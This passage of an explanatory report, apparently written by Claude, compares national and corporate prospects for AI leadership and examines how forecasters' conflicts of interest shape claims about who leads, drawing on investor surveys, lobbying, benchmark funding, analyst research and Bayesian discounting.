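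**United Kingdom.** Britain's position depends on whether DeepMind counts as British. One trader cited DeepMind as the reason to pick Britain, but another replied that Google owns the lab and that the United States would stop Britain from nationalising it. Britain's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, gives the government a better understanding of frontier models than Germany's has. Understanding other countries' models helps in negotiations, but it doesn't put Britain ahead in building advanced AI.

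**France** has Mistral, the strongest European developer that isn't part of an American company. France has also announced €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, more than eight times the upper estimate for the Schwarz campus. If Mistral had all the computing power this would fund, it could plausibly reach the frontier. But the plan covers infrastructure for the whole country, and announced investments often take years to become working data centres.

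The United Arab Emirates could get more chips than any European country. Under a deal with Washington, it might import up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, five times as many as the whole Schwarz campus could hold. Chatham House thinks energy could become the main limit on AI by 2030, and that cheap power is perhaps the best bargaining tool for countries like the Emirates. But many of the chips may serve American companies, and Washington decides how many the Emirates gets.

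One trader who had lived in Japan for 20 years bet on the country, partly out of loyalty, and thought English speakers underrated it. The trader conceded that Japan's planners could reasonably claim success only in robotics, which makes Japan a direct rival to Germany in industrial AI. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, so South Korea is very important to the industry even if none of its models ever leads.

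**Canada.** The government's stake ties Canada closely to Cohere. Gomez says the new money will make Cohere the largest AI company outside the United States. That is true at most of its value among specialist AI companies, since Alibaba and ByteDance are far larger and also build models. Cohere's customers care more about controlling their data than about having the highest-scoring model, so the company could do very well without ever leading a ranking.

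### What would have to happen

A country outside the United States and China could have the best public model if its scientists found a method that larger labs couldn't copy, or if an alliance spent hundreds of billions of dollars with Washington's consent. It could also take the lead if American and Chinese labs paused for long enough. In 2025 the best European models were six to twelve months behind, so a joint pause of two years might give Mistral time to catch up. But the American and Chinese governments would have little reason to pause if other countries could carry on, and they could deny chips to any that tried.

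For Germany, the first useful evidence will come soon after February 2027, when SPRIND's jury cuts the ten teams to at most six. If no German team remains, Germany will have almost no chance of leading through a new kind of model. If a German team wins in 2028, it will still need to raise the €1 billion.

The industrial claim needs a test that its supporters agree to in advance. A fair test would be whether, by the end of 2028, a German-developed model can beat Google's and the best Chinese models at a fixed set of factory tasks, on machines that none of the developers had used in training. German companies could supply the machines and tasks, and would learn from the result which model to buy.

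## How conflicts of interest affect the forecasts

Most people who publicly predict which country or company will lead in AI gain something if others believe them. A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or otherwise, that gives a forecaster a reason to favour one answer. It tends to influence which measure a forecaster picks, which results reach the public, and what the forecaster asks for alongside the prediction, but it rarely leads anyone to invent numbers.

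### Investors

In December 2025, Tully, Redfern and colleagues estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic earned 40% of what businesses spent on language models, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. They work for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is a major investor in Anthropic. They disclosed the investment with an asterisk beside Anthropic's name and a note at the end.

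Such notes can get lost when others repeat a figure. Menlo's previous estimate, 32%, came from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers. *Changing of the guard*, on the German site heise online, repeated it as news of a new market leader, but Gülen's (2025) *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share* did mention Menlo's stake.

The 40% is an estimate built from a survey of 495 American decision-makers, who reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company and compared the results with published accounts. The figure covers only what businesses pay to connect their own software to a model, a market that Menlo put at $12.5 billion. Menlo counted assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work separately, in a category worth $7.2 billion. Anthropic's lead in the first market was worth

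(0.40 − 0.27) × $12.5 billion ≈ $1.6 billion

which is about 23% of the second. If OpenAI's share of the assistant market was more than 23 points above Anthropic's, OpenAI took more business money in total. That seems quite likely, given how many people use ChatGPT.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture firm, has invested in OpenAI. Its survey gave OpenAI about 56% of business spending on models, so each firm found its own investment in first place. The surveys covered different companies, and at least part of the gap probably comes from what each counted as spending. Andreessen Horowitz also reported that Anthropic had gained more ground since May 2025 than any other frontier lab, a trend that was bad for its investment.

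Menlo was right about the direction. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's, even after adjusting for their different accounting. Menlo's stake seems to have affected which market it chose to measure more than how it calculated the results.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States must lead, and that China could still compete by building more data centres and stealing American algorithms. The essays' website also announced that Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. A year later the firm managed more than $1.5 billion, much of it invested in companies that supply chips, power and data centres.

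Readers who accept Aschenbrenner's argument will want more data centres and power stations, which would raise the value of the shares his fund holds. But he apparently held these views before he invested in them, and he will lose money if AI stalls. His stake suggests that he is sincere, but it is little evidence that his forecast is accurate.

Aschenbrenner expected Western labs to stay well ahead in algorithms unless China stole them, and American models do still lead. His essays also argued that China's chips were good enough and that power and construction would limit the largest clusters. In 2026, China has plenty of power but is still short of chips. This error made the race look closer than it was, which was in the fund's interest, but one error isn't enough to tell whether the fund influenced the forecast.

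### Forecasts that come with a request

On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". According to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks*, Huang cited China's cheaper energy and looser regulation. Within hours Nvidia released a statement in which Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind America" and urged the United States to win over developers worldwide.

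Nvidia had a lot to gain from a change of policy. Washington was still banning sales of the company's most advanced chips to China, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), and Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to roughly zero, according to Tom's Hardware. CEO Jensen Huang owned about 3.61% of Nvidia when he resigned in November 2026, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). With Nvidia worth $4 trillion, that stake came to about $144 billion.

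The two statements contradict each other, since China can't be both the likely winner and always slightly behind. Yet both support the same request, for lighter regulation at home and more freedom to sell abroad, so the forecasts probably aren't the reason for it. Neither statement fits Epoch AI's data, in which Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

OpenAI made a similar argument in March 2025, in its proposals for the White House AI plan. It warned that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. The warning was partly correct, because China's lag had fallen from its peak of 14 months in May 2024. But the smaller lag did not show that copyright law would decide the contest, and OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits at the time.

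Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for stricter controls on chip exports in a January 2025 essay. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek for customers, so it would gain if DeepSeek had fewer chips. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months old. Epoch and the US government's testers later found a similar gap, so his estimate was accurate despite his conflict of interest.

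The public can't always tell who is paying for messages about AI policy. In October 2025 the backers of Leading the Future, a fund that spends on elections, launched a nonprofit called Build American AI. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the nonprofit aimed to replace state AI rules with federal regulation, and it does not have to disclose its donors. Leading the Future's supporters include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

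In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Lorenz learned of the campaign because the organisers offered her the work, according to the newsletter Obsolete. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes suggested scripts in which creators would mention the race with China while cooking or looking after their children. According to the Russian news site The Insider, OpenAI said it had no corporate ties to either group linked to the campaign and had given them no money, but this doesn't cover personal donations by its president, Greg Brockman.

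People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cited the story as evidence that Americans were exaggerating the Chinese threat. The site belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and China gains if American voters see no reason for export controls. Paid promotion shows that someone wanted people to worry about China, but it isn't evidence about how strong Chinese models are.

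Other campaigns pushed for chip sales to China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles praised the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The evidence is that the shortened links contain a tracking address that points to a marketing firm called Urban Legend. This identifies the go-between but not the client, so it doesn't show that Nvidia paid. The publisher, the Midas Project, also has an interest, since it campaigns against AI companies.

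Companies that favour stricter rules also spend money on politics. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and wealthy people in the industry donated more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

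Interests do not all push the estimate of China's position in one direction.

| Who | What they want | The most useful picture of China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip sales to China, lighter regulation | Level or ahead |
| Build American AI | Federal rules in place of state ones | Catching up fast |
| Supporters of chip controls, including Anthropic | Tighter controls | A serious rival, but short of chips |
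| US Commerce Department | Credit for American policy | Far behind |
| Chinese developers | Customers | Level |
| Chinese state media | An end to export controls | No threat |
| Advocates of an American slowdown | Time for safety work | Far behind |

Because of these differences, a reader can use estimates from interested parties as upper and lower limits. DeepSeek's published results for its V4 Pro model implied a lag of about two months, while the Commerce Department's testers estimated about eight. DeepSeek had a reason to understate the lag and the testers had a reason to overstate it, so the true figure is probably between two and eight months, or close to one end if one side measured fairly.

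### Judges with a side

The testers at CAISI work for the Commerce Department, which also administers American chip controls. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to declare that American AI dominates. The government has reasons to like such a result, because it makes American companies look good, discourages people from buying Chinese models and suggests that the chip controls work.

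The best check on CAISI's results is to compare them with those of testers who have other employers. Epoch AI's estimate of the average Chinese lag is only a month shorter than CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also published a result less favorable to the United States, the shorter lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A bias large enough to make a Chinese lead look like an American one would be very hard to reconcile with these measurements.

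**Epoch AI and FrontierMath.** Evaluators can also depend on the companies they test. Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath problems in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known who was paying.

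Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set hidden from OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and called the lack of openness a mistake. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%.

The drop does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the company had used more computing power in December, the public model was a different version, and the set of problems had changed. Epoch published a score that embarrassed its funder, which counts in its favour. Its index also combines many benchmarks, so one compromised test would not move a company far, and the index has since ranked Anthropic above OpenAI. The affair is a better reason to check who owns a benchmark than to distrust all of Epoch's measurements.

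Organisations that want public money are instead tempted to describe a country as far enough behind to need help but close enough for the help to work. The German industry association Bitkom took its start-up figures from Stanford, so readers don't have to trust Bitkom to accept them. SPRIND's competition makes sense only if nobody yet knows what will follow today's language models. Readers can't look up that judgement, so it deserves more scepticism than Bitkom's figures.

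### Staff who bet and models that vote

Employees who know when a new model will come out can bet on the release. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop staff from using confidential information in prediction markets, and that bets on one OpenAI release had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

An employee who bets on their own company's releases has an unusual conflict of interest, because they profit only by being right. An engineer who knows that a model will launch on Thursday can buy a contract for 30 cents that pays $1, more than tripling their money. The purchase raises the price, which gives other people a better forecast, while whoever sold the contract loses money. But staff may also be able to influence the release. Someone with a large bet on a December release has a reason to rush safety checks or mislead colleagues outside the project. A sudden price jump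 in a thinly traded contract may therefore be good evidence about a release date, but it also suggests that ordinary traders should stay away.

People also ask AI models to predict which company will lead, although the competing companies make those models. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models discussed which of their makers had the best chance of reaching AGI. Five chose Google, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had first chosen OpenAI. Only Grok 4.1 Fast chose its own maker, xAI, throughout. In a second Opper debate with newer models, five of six chose OpenAI as the organisation that would reach AGI first, and Claude Opus 4.7 chose Google.

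Over both debates, three of the 12 final votes went to the voter's own maker. Random choices would have produced about two, so the votes show no strong bias toward the voters' own makers, though 12 votes are far too few to rule it out. The larger problem is that the answer changed completely between two similar questions. The models also read one another's arguments before the final vote, which encourages them to agree. Some of their information was old: DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, described OpenAI's o-series, from 2024 and 2025, as recent. Anthropic received no votes in either debate, but it ranked first on Epoch's index in June 2026.

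Claude, an AI model built by Anthropic, wrote this text, so its claims about Anthropic and its rivals need the same scrutiny.

### Whether interested forecasters do worse

Research on stock analysts offers the closest parallel with enough cases to count. An investment bank earns fees for helping a company sell shares to the public, and often also employs analysts who advise investors whether to buy those shares.

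Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied "buy" recommendations for companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. After adjusting for company size, shares recommended by the bank that had sold them lost about 5% over the following year, while shares recommended by other banks gained about 13%.

A difference in analysts' skill is unlikely to explain why other banks' recommendations did better. Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of clients and non-clients, and 12 of 14 banks did better when they recommended non-clients. Other banks may also have chosen better companies to write about, which this comparison does not test.

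The effect of a conflict of interest also depends on the type of forecast. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, found that analysts at banks that had underwritten a company's share offerings gave it more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-run growth than other analysts did. Their forecasts of the company's next earnings were generally no higher. Earnings forecasts can be checked within months, whereas recommendations are vague and growth forecasts can't be checked for years.

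For AI, the evidence on analysts suggests trusting someone with a stake in the outcome more on next quarter's revenue than on who will build superintelligence. The comparison is limited because analysts had a direct source of fees and thousands of their forecasts are on record. Nobody has a comparable record of AI companies' predictions about who will lead.

### Inside knowledge against bias

The best recent check on AI forecasters, however, found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

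These forecasts were far off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though he had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

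Three cautions apply to this scoring:

- It is informal. Company leaders mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, while superforecasters answered precise questions, so the groups were not sitting the same test.
- When progress is fast, whoever expects the most looks best. In a slow period the same optimism would have looked like salesmanship.
- Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics had called the article hype, so the result is a welcome one for its author. Todd does report several personal misses, including a forecast of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% in September.

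Outside forecasters look better in a survey reviewed by Epoch AI, which asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Over that one-year horizon, they came close on most tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their largest miss was on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. Todd's larger misses mostly involved longer horizons or events with no trend to extend.

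Company leaders have also missed by more than Todd's summary suggests. Gizmodo reported that in late 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Todd's rule allows up to three times as long, which extends the deadline from 12 months to as many as 36, or the end of 2027. The forecast could still come true by then, but anyone who planned around the original date was wrong.

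Why might people with a stake do better than people without one? They see unreleased models, internal tests and plans for the next training run. Bias and ignorance both produce errors, and statisticians combine them in one formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider's forecasts of when something will happen have no bias but typically miss by 12 months in either direction. Their mean squared error is 12², or 144. An insider's forecasts are six months too early on average and typically vary from that average by six months, so their mean squared error is 6² + 6², or 72. The insider's forecasts are more accurate despite the bias. A reader who knows the size of the bias can add six months to each of the insider's dates and reduce the error to 36.

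The correction requires knowing the size of the bias. Todd's scoring gives a rough idea of it for forecasts of AI's pace, but nobody has done the same for claims about which company leads. Inside knowledge is also less useful for those claims. Amodei can see Anthropic's unreleased models but not Google's, so he has to guess about Google's when he compares the two companies.

Self-selection is another source of bias, separate from financial interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies that develop them. If so, an AI company's staff could all be sincere and still be unusually optimistic as a group. Giving up their shares would not remove this bias, and averaging the forecasts of many employees would do little to reduce it.

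### How much to discount a claim

When someone with a conflict of interest makes a claim, it is better to ask how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false than to ignore the claim or assume the opposite, as people commonly do. Readers can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the claim should change their estimate.

Take a company that has a 30% chance of leading. Its chief executive would claim the lead 95% of the time if the company really led, and 90% of the time if it didn't. After hearing the claim, the chance is

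(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 31%

The claim is worth one percentage point. Now suppose that a neutral judge, who is right 70% of the time whether or not the company leads, names it as the leader:

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 50%

The judge is far from perfect, but the judge's answer moves the estimate by 20 points because it depends on the facts. Only the ratio between the two chances matters, which is 0.95 to 0.90 for the chief and 0.70 to 0.30 for the judge. The table applies the same rule to other statements. All the percentages are invented.

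| Statement | Chance of it if the company leads | Chance of it if it doesn't | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chief claims the lead | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| A neutral judge names it | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Its chief claims the lead on a test that outsiders can repeat | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| Its chief declines to claim the lead | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| A rival's chief says that it leads | 20% | 2% | 81% |

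A claim that others can check needs much less discounting, because a false one would soon embarrass the person who made it. Lin and McNichols found the same pattern in earnings forecasts. The discount should therefore depend on both the size of the person's stake and the chance that a false claim would be caught.

Repeating a claim adds no evidence for it. If a second neutral judge tested the models independently and reached the same verdict, the estimate would rise from 50% to 70%. A newspaper report of the first judge's verdict would leave it at 50%, however many people read it. Menlo's market figure appeared in many articles, but it came from one survey by one investor.

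The percentages are hard to choose because a reader who dislikes a company can always decide that its chief executive would say anything, and dismiss every claim it makes. The best defence against this is the company's past behaviour. If it has regularly published results in which competitors won, as Google did with some of Gemini 4's coding scores, its claims to be ahead deserve more credit.

### Admissions against interest

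People seldom say things that hurt them unless they are true, and courts have long given such statements extra weight. Evidence on stock analysts supports this idea. *Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) covers recommendations from 1996 to 2003. Independent firms' buy recommendations did better than investment banks' by about eight percentage points a year, while the banks' hold and sell recommendations did better by about 4.5 points. An investment bank that may want a company's business has a reason to avoid criticising it, so its criticism is more informative than its praise.

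IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Musk said Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. This looks like a clear admission against interest, since Musk controls xAI and wants people to buy Grok.

Musk also had reasons to make it. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, for $1.25 billion a month, according to The Standard, and later expansions will more than double that. Musk had little to lose by praising a large customer. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explains that he was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, when SpaceX and Anthropic made their deal. And users would soon be able to test Grok 4.8 themselves, so they would have quickly noticed if he had exaggerated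 its abilities.

The admission also came with a forecast that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Musk had done the same in September, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). He ranked Grok 4.7 level with Anthropic's older Opus 5.0, but said that Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available, and that AGI would arrive with Grok 5. His modesty about the current model makes these forecasts sound more believable.

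Musk would be unlikely to call Grok 4.8 worse if it were better, so that part of his remark is credible. But it adds little, because Grok 4.7 was already about 12 points behind Opus 5.5 on the Vals Index. A reader who was 90% sure that Grok trailed might now be 99% sure. His praise is weaker evidence that Anthropic leads OpenAI or Google, because he had an interest in pleasing a customer and annoying an enemy.

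The admission does not make the forecast about Grok 5 more credible. Musk would probably predict success for the next model whether or not it was on course, so his prediction is very weak evidence. The forecast does have a deadline, which is unusual for a claim of this kind, and it will be wrong if Grok 5 has not passed Opus 5.5 by 10 February 2027.
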